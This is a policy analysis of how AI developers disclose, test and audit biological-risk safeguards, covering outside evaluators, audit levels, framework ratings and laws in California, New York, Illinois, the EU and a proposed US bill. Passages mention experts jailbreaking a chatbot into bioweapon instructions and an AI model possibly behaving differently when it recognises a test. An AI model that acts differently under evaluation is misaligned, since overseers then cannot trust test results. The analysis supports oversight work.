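SecureBio's separate report on GPT-6.2 Astra helps readers judge the outside testing by listing the versions tested, giving the dates of access, and explaining that the scores exclude refusals. SecureBio had the model for 18 days before it delivered its final report, and OpenAI launched the model four days later. STREAM includes a criterion on the time between results and release because a company that gets results just before launch has little chance to act on them. In this case, OpenAI received preliminary findings 18 days before launch and used the time to repair the refusals.

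None of these documents can show how the safeguards perform months later. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) makes this criticism of model cards, and SecureBio now regularly repeats its refusal test on models from ten developers. Between 6 October and 5 November, most results changed little, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A scientist who had read only the launch report would not have known about this change. Developers could repeat refusal tests and publish the dated results themselves. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 already has a change log where such results would fit.

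## What a reader can conclude from a public report

A model report is a company's account of its own work, so readers have to take much of it on trust even if it meets every reporting standard. Anyone can check whether the company's conclusion follows from the scores it published. Checking the scores requires access to the model, checking how the company ran its tests requires access to its records, and nobody can yet check some of the most important claims.

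### What it would take to verify each claim

| Claim | What would verify it | What would still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The published scores justify the classification | The text alone | Whether the scores are right |
| The model reached a certain score | Access to the model, the questions and a version that does not refuse | Whether better elicitation would raise the score |
| The product refuses most dangerous requests | Access to the product | How it handles disguised requests, and how other products behave |
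| The company ran a test before launch, on the version it released | Test logs and release records | Whether the company altered or withheld records |
| A classifier is active on every platform | The settings for every product and customer | Whether the settings changed after the inspection |
| Monitoring catches misuse | Case records and trials with test accounts, but only in part | How many attackers nobody noticed |
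| The overall risk is low | Nothing yet available | How many people would try, and how much the model would help them |

A careful reader can learn a good deal from the text of a public report. STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, relies only on that text. Readers of OpenAI's system card for Astra could see that the High classification was a matter of judgement, but they could hardly have spotted the card's misleading web-search comparison before OpenAI corrected it.

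Testers with access to a model can disprove some claims more easily than they can confirm them. If a company states that a classifier protects every product, a tester can refute the claim by finding one that is unprotected. Finding that the classifier works in the main chat app does not confirm the claim, because other products may lack it. To confirm it, someone would have to inspect the settings for every product, including those the company runs for particular customers.

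Even complete records would not show how well monitoring works. A company that closes 40 malicious accounts has caught 89% of all such accounts if it missed five others, but only 1% if it missed 4,000, and its records would list the same 40 either way. The company can estimate how many it missed by having testers imitate attackers and counting how many of them it detects, but the estimate holds only for attackers who behave like the testers.

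*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits, based on how much the auditor must take on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor spends a few weeks on one system and accepts most of the company's statements, but can switch off the system's safety classifiers, which is enough access to run a private set of biology questions. At AAL-2, the auditor spends months reading internal documents, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests, and confirms that customers are using the model that was tested. This could expose a company that published only its favourable results. At AAL-3, the auditor can inspect every system over several years. AAL-4 is meant to detect deliberate deception, including hidden systems without safeguards.

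Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and the top two levels not yet feasible. Several contributors work for organisations that could gain business from more auditing because they test, certify or insure AI products. The levels are still useful, because "independently audited" could describe a three-week test or a multi-year inspection. No level of audit would establish that the overall risk is low, since an audit examines the company and not the people who might attack.

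### How a true report can mislead

A report can mislead readers even if every result in it is accurate, because the company may have run ten tests and published only the six most reassuring results. A similar omission occurred in medicine in 2000, when a journal article on a large trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx left out three heart attacks among patients taking the drug. Doctors could not see the omission from the article, and Merck kept selling Vioxx until 2004, when another trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An AI developer could guard against such omissions by giving an outside body a list of its planned tests before starting them. That body could then ask about any test missing from the report.

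Accurate results can also mislead if the test conditions differ from ordinary use. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators had relied on laboratory tests, and they discovered the deception after researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on the road. An AI model that can recognise a test might also behave differently during it, even if nobody at its developer intended this.

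An honest developer can create a similar problem by testing a model only with its safeguards on. The results show how the finished product behaves, but not how much help someone would get after bypassing the safeguards. Testing only without safeguards overstates what an ordinary user can obtain. Readers need both sets of results, clearly labeled.

Reports can also leave out whole deployments. Companies run many versions of a model, including previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers and internal research models. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. In an invented example, a filter blocks 98% of dangerous requests in a company's main products, while a partner's product with 2% of the traffic has no filter. If that product also receives 2% of the dangerous requests, the company can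 truthfully report that it blocks 96% of them overall, even though an attacker who finds the partner's product faces no filter.

A report can be accurate at launch and out of date a few weeks later. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift", and it can happen even if the model stays the same. A new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for sending questions to other models can change how much help a user gets. When SecureBio repeated BioTIER in July, refusal rates had shifted, which shows how quickly a launch report can become outdated. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the conditions they depend on and to expire when those conditions change. Developers could apply the same rule to their own reports.

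Readers also have little evidence about attacks that safeguards have prevented. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic said in September it had repeatedly shut down attempts at misuse, including research that could have supported bioweapons work. Without a public record of such cases, outsiders can't count them or judge whether the company's suspicions were right. The company has good reasons for secrecy, since details could help the next attacker or defame an innocent scientist, but secrecy also keeps the best evidence for monitoring inside the company.

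The absence of a catastrophe is no substitute for that evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's virus-making scenario, the median expert put the annual chance of a major epidemic at 1.25% without strong safeguards and 0.4% with them. The chance of a year without such an epidemic would therefore be:

without the safeguards = 100% − 1.25% = 98.75%

with the safeguards = 100% − 0.4% = 99.6%

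A quiet year is almost equally likely whether or not the safeguards work, so it is very weak evidence that they do. On these figures, it would take about 80 quiet years in a row to double the odds that they work.

### Who checks, what they see and who pays

Developers increasingly invite outsiders to test their models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says these assessments can confirm a company's claims and complement internal teams' work with added expertise. Most outside evaluators see little that an ordinary user can't. Brundage and colleagues found that only a few get early or privileged access, usually under confidential contracts. Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of this work.

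| Outside body | Access | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models before release, by voluntary agreement, with some trials of deeper access | Their governments |
| SecureBio | Versions close to launch, and versions without safeguards if the developer provides them | Some developers cover the costs; for other assessments SecureBio takes no funding |
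| Evaluators hired by the European Commission | A contract to build and run tests, with no announced access to unreleased models | The Commission |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Leading models, for its own research | The UK government, with contributions in kind from AI companies |

Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI and CAISI have found problems that developers fixed before release. Some government institutes have also seen a model's written reasoning and the developer's internal documents, which would help them judge whether a low score reflects a real lack of ability. Reid (2026) reported in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that the government is giving UK AISI an extra 120 million. The article gives the sum in euros, but its dollar conversion matches pounds.

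The public learns only part of what these institutes find. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes a test in which a journalist watched four experts get a chatbot to provide instructions for making a biological weapon after it had first refused. For safety reasons, the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. That was sensible, but readers therefore can't compare the result with the developer's own report on its safeguards. According to a summary from UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods while withholding hazardous datasets and what they learn from jailbreaks.

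Governments are also trying to agree on how outsiders should test AI models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which includes Britain, the United States and the European Union, published guidance for evaluators in July. The guidance does not cover tests of safeguards, although developers now rely on safeguards to justify releasing most of their leading models.

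SecureBio is more open about its terms. It belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, and helped write the Forum's AEF-1 standard. Under its version of the standard, SecureBio chooses its own methods, discloses which versions of a model it tested, and says publicly if its access was too limited to support a judgement. It never accepts payment that depends on the result. Developers see each report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

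SecureBio also tries to stop developers from tuning their models to its tests. It holds some questions back, as it did with BioTIER, and it gives developers overall scores instead of results for each question, so they can't tell which answers to improve.

These rules make SecureBio's reports better evidence than an anonymous mention of "external testing" in a system card. They don't remove every conflict of interest, because the developer decides whether to invite an evaluator back, and that gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient even when no payment depends on the result. SecureBio also enforces its own rules. Nobody can make a developer provide a version of its model without safeguards, so if SecureBio doesn't get one, it can only tell readers that it didn't.

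Public funding gives evaluators a client other than the developer. In February, SecureBio (2026) announced that it had joined a FAR.AI-led consortium that will monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for the European Commission over three years. SecureBio will supply existing tests, build new ones, measure how human experts do on them, and set up the software to run them consistently. It had already won a contract from CAISI for similar work.

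The Commission will therefore use some of the same tests as the companies it oversees, including the Virology Capabilities Test. This makes results easier to compare, but a fault in a shared test could mislead the developer and the Commission in the same way. The pool of specialists is small. Besides SecureBio and FAR.AI, the consortium includes GovAI, which proposed a common standard for safeguards, and Nemesys Insights, which helped create a biothreat benchmark.

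The UK AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October 2026, will start by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* describes it as an independent non-profit with £100 million of government funding. Its announced tasks do not include checking developers' models or safeguards.

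OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Credits are a reasonable way to support research that needs powerful models, but if the lab began to evaluate those models, it would be judging the products of companies that had supplied up to two-thirds of its initial resources.

Outside checks in other industries have failed when they depended too heavily on the company being checked. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron's collapse as an example of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also describe how America's aviation regulator came to let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees meant to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from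 management. An outside evaluator that only reviews a developer's own test results could end up like that regulator, formally responsible but with too little independent knowledge.

Paying evaluators from a common pool would make them less dependent on any single company they test. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers all pay into a fund, because philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the work. The Frontier Model Forum would help start the fund, but it represents the companies being tested, so someone else would need to choose the evaluators and decide what they publish.

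### What a framework score measures

Outside organisations also rate the companies' safety frameworks, which they can do without access to any model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation SaferAI, scores 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

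The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any company has made on each criterion would score 54%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational, so 34% is not a failing grade. The gap between the median and 54% is more informative, because it consists of commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

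These scores measure what companies have written down. A company might do more than its framework requires, or less. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also give credit for having a process without judging its quality, so a company could score well for defining a biological threshold that it had set much too high.

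Because governance counts for a quarter of the total, a company could raise its rating substantially without changing any safeguards. Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance and 20% overall. If it matched the best governance commitments in the industry, which would score 75%, its total would rise to about 36%, higher than Anthropic's, even if Gemini's filters stayed the same.

Ratings also depend on what the raters count. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers practices beyond the frameworks. The edition that Stelling and colleagues cite has 33 indicators in six domains. The index rates Google DeepMind above Meta, but SaferAI put Meta one percentage point ahead, mainly because Meta made more explicit written commitments. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third.

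Ratings also go out of date quickly. SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, so its score does not reflect that in February 2026 the company weakened its commitment to pause. Ratings are still a good way to find vague promises and to see whether a company has weakened its commitments. Specific commitments are also easier to audit, because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to act "as appropriate".

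Comparing the framework scores with SecureBio's BioTIER results from April and May 2026 shows how little they reveal about safeguards.

| Company | Framework score | Dangerous or dual-use prompts wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 4.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32.8% (GPT-5.5) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 54.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 16% | 19.8% (Grok 4.20) |

Anthropic and OpenAI had almost the same framework score, but OpenAI's model let through about seven times as many prompts as Anthropic's. xAI had the lowest framework score of the four companies, yet its model refused more prompts than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's. Four companies are too few to establish a pattern. By July, Gemini had also overtaken Grok on the same test.

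## What the law already makes developers disclose

For years, developers of the most capable AI models decided for themselves what to tell the public about biological risk. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now passed laws that require some disclosure, though New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027. These laws make companies explain in general terms how they manage catastrophic risks, but none requires them to publish details of specific biological safeguards, such as how often a classifier misses a dangerous request.

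### What the four laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. It is a milder successor to SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024 and which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and moved companies' assessments of models they use internally out of public view, according to a California Legislature analysis.

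New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Both resemble the California law, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that Illinois was the first state to require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit. The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever it is based. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law, her office said companies would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and the state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

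The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and a voluntary code explains how to meet them. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the code's safety chapter over nine months, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that doesn't sign the code must show another way that it complies with the Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

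The table compares the four laws. The California column follows the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the European column combines the Act with the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). An operation is a single calculation during training.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. | Developers above the same computing threshold | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
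| **What the public gets** | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| **What goes only to a regulator** | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks from internal use | Incident reports | The full framework and model report, and reports of serious incidents |
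| **What a company may redact** | Material that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | New York allows similar redactions | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| **Independent checks** | No audit required | Illinois requires a yearly audit of large developers | The code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the Commission can test models itself |
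| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | New York: $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with annual revenue of $40 billion would owe at most $1 million for breaking California's law once, whereas the European maximum would be $1.2 billion.

California's revenue test also leaves a gap. A start-up that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year doesn't have to publish a safety framework or say anything about biological tests. It must still publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses.

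### How the laws define biological risk

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. The threshold of 50 people is far lower than OpenAI's, which is in the thousands.

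The law does not define "expert-level". OpenAI's High threshold concerns help for novices, and instructions clear enough for a novice to follow might count as expert-level because they replace an expert. But a company could argue otherwise, because an expert would learn nothing from them. How the term is read could affect which biological tests a company must summarise for the public.

SB 53 also excludes information that people could already find in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general AI model trained on broad data, so a developer can't dismiss a risk by pointing out that a rival's chatbot already gives the same answer.

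The European Act's definition of systemic risk covers large-scale harm to public health, safety or society from the most capable models. The definition doesn't mention weapons, but an introductory recital gives lower barriers to developing them as an example. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* explicitly requires signatories to assess "risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents". These include making attacks easier for more people and making them more damaging. The mention of accidents makes this broader than California's definition, which concerns weapons.

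### Models built for biology

Most biological design tools probably fall outside all of these laws. ESM3, the protein model whose developers left viral proteins out of its training data, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a hundredth of the American states' threshold and a tenth of the European one. California's law also applies only to models designed for general use.

The EU can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the computing threshold, and under the Act, the Commission's scientific advisers must consider whether a model works with biological sequences. But the model must first count as general-purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* finds that the Commission's guidelines contradict the Act's evident concern with biology. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more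 than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. ESM3 passes the first test but seems to fail the second because it produces proteins.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, call the Act's wording ambiguous. They trace how ESM3 could contribute at different stages of an attack, and conclude that it would be desirable for the Act's systemic-risk duties to apply to such models. Those duties would require developers to assess and reduce dual-use risks. A company could still reasonably read the current guidelines as leaving ESM3 out.

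GPT-Rosalind-6, a language model adapted for biology, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, so it took as much computing to train. Only approved organisations can use it, but SB 53 counts a model as deployed once any outside party can use it, unless the main purpose of giving access is to develop or evaluate the model. Restricting access to vetted biologists therefore does not exempt a company from reporting.

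### What the public would learn about one classifier

Suppose a company protects a new model with a classifier that blocks 95% of dangerous biology requests in testing. It also blocks 0.5% of harmless requests and performs much worse on one subject than on the others.

In California, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches "applying mitigations" to catastrophic risks. A statement that it uses automated filters might be enough to comply. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. If its framework includes a commitment to use a classifier, the summary should therefore mention it. But the law doesn't specifically require the developer to disclose the classifier's detection rate, its false-alarm rate, or any subject on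 which it performs poorly.

Even if the company put those figures in its report, it could black some of them out to protect public safety. It would have to describe what kind of material it had removed and why, as far as safety allowed, and keep the original for five years. This resembles good practice for information hazards, with the important exception that no independent body has to confirm that the removed material was dangerous.

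People in New York and Illinois would probably learn much the same. But in Illinois, an auditor could compare the company's promises with its records and might find that a partner's product had been running without the classifier. The auditor would have much less to check if the company had promised only "appropriate safeguards".

A company that signed the European code would tell the regulator far more. Its model report to the Commission's AI Office must describe all the safeguards it has put in place, explain why they are adequate and state their limitations. The report should therefore include the weak subject if the company knows about it. The company must publish a short summary only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. That summary would describe the safeguards at a high level, and the company can remove anything that would help people evade them.

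| | What the public would learn | What a regulator or auditor would learn |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably that the company uses a classifier | Little more, unless the state investigates |
| New York | Much the same | Little more, unless the state investigates |
| Illinois | Much the same | Whether the classifier ran as promised, if the auditor checks |
| European Union | At most, a high-level description | How the classifier works, why the company considers it adequate, and its known limitations |

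The difference also matters if the classifier changes after launch. In California, a company has to publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but the company's own framework explains how it decides what counts as substantial. A company could plausibly decide that a drop in refusals like the one SecureBio found in GPT-5.5 in July 2026 did not require a new report. Under the European code, signatories must update the report they gave the AI Office if something materially undermines their reasons for accepting the risk. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

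The authorities might not learn of a discovered weakness either. Under SB 53, a researcher's discovery of a reusable way past the classifier isn't a critical safety incident. The company has to report biological misuse only once a catastrophic risk has caused actual harm. It then has 15 days, or 24 hours if it discovers an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, although the company might have to update its model report because of a weakness.

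SB 53 is strictest about false statements. If a company said its classifier protected every product when it knew that one was unprotected, it could face a penalty for misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. The law exempts honest and reasonable mistakes. A company can reduce its legal exposure by saying less, because a vague account contains fewer claims that could turn out to be false.

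### California's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

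A year after the law passed, the second half of this approach was much less developed than the first. Singer and colleagues found that California still had to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They want the state to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The report's contributors know the subject well, but one has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and two have joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

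The documents that companies published in 2026 show that SB 53 gives them wide discretion over what to disclose. OpenAI published scores for both dangerous and harmless biology requests, while Meta left out the false-alarm rate and Anthropic left out the detection rate. All three went well beyond the basic facts that the law lists, but readers still couldn't compare their safeguards. A requirement to publish "summaries" does little to fix this, because companies can still choose which numbers to include.

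The law sets a minimum for disclosure. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in 2025, but a large developer that did the same now with a model above the computing threshold would risk a penalty. It would also risk a penalty for breaking its own framework, so a voluntary promise is legally binding for as long as it stays in the framework.

SB 53 lets a company change the commitments in its framework if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A company can also keep its more ambitious commitments in a separate document, as OpenAI does with its Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI failed to keep one of those extra commitments, it might not have broken the framework SB 53 requires, though a misleading statement about the practice could still be an offence.

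California also has few routine ways to discover violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The law protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a danger or a violation. Late amendments removed this protection for contractors, although developers often rely on outside biologists for red-teaming.

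The public will see little of what California learns, because incident reports and employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must publish yearly summaries, but these may include only anonymous, combined information. The summaries could show how many serious incidents companies reported, but not which model or safeguard failed.

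### California's new rules for auditors

California began to address the shortage of independent checks in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for AI auditors. In the CBS News article *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect the industry simply to assess itself.

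According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the state's laws control who may carry out certain audits. They do not make developers hire an auditor. From January 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law will have to register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could affect their judgement. They also may not assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the company within the previous year.

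A second, voluntary tier lets the state approve "independent verification organisations", which must meet further government standards. Companies have some reason to hire one, because an audit can help reduce their liability if their AI causes harm. That incentive may be weak for biological attacks, which are unlikely in any one year but could cause more damage than a company could pay for.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to speed up the work and moved some deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies. They could check, for example, whether a biological classifier is active on every product, which readers cannot confirm from a published summary. Of the three states, only Illinois currently requires an audit.

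### Enforcement in Europe

The European duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can fine the company, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

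These powers go well beyond California's. If a company told the AI Office that its classifier stopped 95% of dangerous requests, the Commission could ask for the underlying results and have specialists repeat the test. It has already hired a consortium that includes SecureBio to build biological evaluations. But these powers are useful only if officials know what to ask for and can interpret what they receive.

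GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a technical report from October 2026, concludes that the rules leave developers too much discretion. It identifies three problems:

- **Results are hard to compare.** Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.
- **Tests concentrate on the ordinary public release.** Trusted access programmes get less consistent attention, though a model with looser restrictions may carry a different risk.
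- **The AI Office can see little of what happens between a warning and a response.** It has limited information about how companies monitor new biological findings, pass them to senior staff and act on them.

The first problem means the AI Office could receive two complete reports and still be unable to tell which model is more dangerous. Public model reports have the same problem. The second problem will grow as companies create more versions of their models for biologists.

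GovAI makes nine recommendations and prioritizes five areas. Developers would evaluate the biological risks of trusted access, report biological uplift in a standard format, and report how well their safeguards work and resist attack. They would also set up procedures for monitoring and reporting biological risks after release, and link each capability threshold to a named response.

That last recommendation would do the most to improve a vague framework. A company now might promise "stronger safeguards" when a model can help novices. If it had to name its responses, it would specify, for example, a biology classifier on every public product and identity checks for anyone exempt from it, and an inspector could check whether those measures existed. However, the five priorities would mainly improve what the AI Office receives, and the public would benefit only if companies or the Office published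 more of it.

Some of the recommendations also need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code, so companies can't be in breach for ignoring them today. GovAI belongs to the consortium that works for the Commission, so it has relevant expertise but also an interest in closer oversight.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The United States has no equivalent federal law. On 23 July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a bill in the House of Representatives to create one. The FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925, would apply to models above the same 10²⁶ threshold as the state laws and give larger developers more duties. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the original bill.

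| Developer | Size, measured over three years | Main duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework, and have a yearly audit of compliance with it |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Have a licensed organisation continually assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

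The bill counts spending as well as revenue, so it would cover some well-funded start-ups that California's revenue test excludes. It would also go beyond SB 53 by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks. Those requirements could call for more than a general description of biological safeguards, though the bill doesn't require this.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, defines catastrophic risk slightly differently from California's law. A model need only provide "assistance that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a biological weapon, rather than "expert-level" assistance, and the minimum scale of harm is the same. This avoids arguments over whether help for a novice is "expert-level", but could lead to arguments over whether an answer that combines a dozen public papers is itself publicly available.

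Licensed verifiers would be the most important addition. A company's yearly audit would cover whether it had followed its own framework. A verifier would also judge whether that framework and its safeguards were good enough, and would have access to unredacted records at any time. The verifier would have to prove its independence from the AI industry. It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be poorly protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it.

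However, the bill would set a weak standard. It would treat risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that brought benefits worth $50 billion a year and created an expected $5 billion of biological harm would pass easily, even if a $50 million classifier could remove nine-tenths of that harm. A better test would be whether each further safeguard is worth its cost.

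The public would see a redacted audit report as well as the company's own documents. But the bill would let companies redact "risk-prevention mechanisms" from their model reports, a category that could easily include the design and weaknesses of a biological classifier. The verifier would see those details, so someone outside the company would check them even if they were kept from the public.

Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day. A company that left a required report unpublished for 30 days could owe $30 million, 30 times California's maximum for one violation. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model for up to 45 days under a provisional order and up to 90 days under a final one. Violating either order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day.

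The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations for catastrophic AI risks. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws it targeted. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the wider package of AI bills could be ready for a vote in December.

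While the bill waited, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House Accord on 29 September that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that broke it would face criticism. Violating the FRONTIER Act could bring daily fines and an order to suspend the company's model.

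Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November, Trahan released a new outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under it, Illinois could probably keep its audit requirement if that were stricter than the federal one. The full text was still unpublished at the end of the month.

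Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report summarised by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would also expand incident reporting, which could matter for biology if it covered serious weaknesses companies find before anyone is hurt.

Congress had still not acted by 2 December, and state legislators, industry representatives and privacy advocates were debating whether federal law should override state law at all (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Trahan will have to reintroduce hers unless both houses act very quickly.

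## Whether disclosure should be mandatory, and in what form

Existing laws let companies choose which facts about their biological safeguards to publish. A stricter law could require every developer to report the same few measurements, such as how often its safeguards miss dangerous requests and how often they block harmless ones.

### Why companies disclose too little by choice

If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the cost would fall on people who had never dealt with its developer. Let h be the expected harm that a safeguard prevents each year, c its cost, and s the share of the harm that the company expects to pay for through lawsuits, lost customers and so on. Society gains from the safeguard whenever h is greater than c, but the company gains only if:

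s × h > c

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm. A company that expects to bear 5% of the harm saves only $25 million, so it loses money by adding the safeguard. Disclosure lets customers, insurers and officials see that the safeguard is missing. Their reactions can raise the share of the harm the company expects to bear, although disclosure alone doesn't make the company pay for it.

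The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* finds that companies' safety frameworks are useful but vulnerable to competitive pressure. Safeguards use computing power and annoy paying customers. A company that publishes a poor result also looks worse than a rival that publishes nothing, so each has a reason to wait for the others. A disclosure law would make them all report at once and stop a company from quietly abandoning a practice when it became inconvenient. In February 2026, Anthropic was free to drop its pledge to pause development because the pledge was voluntary.

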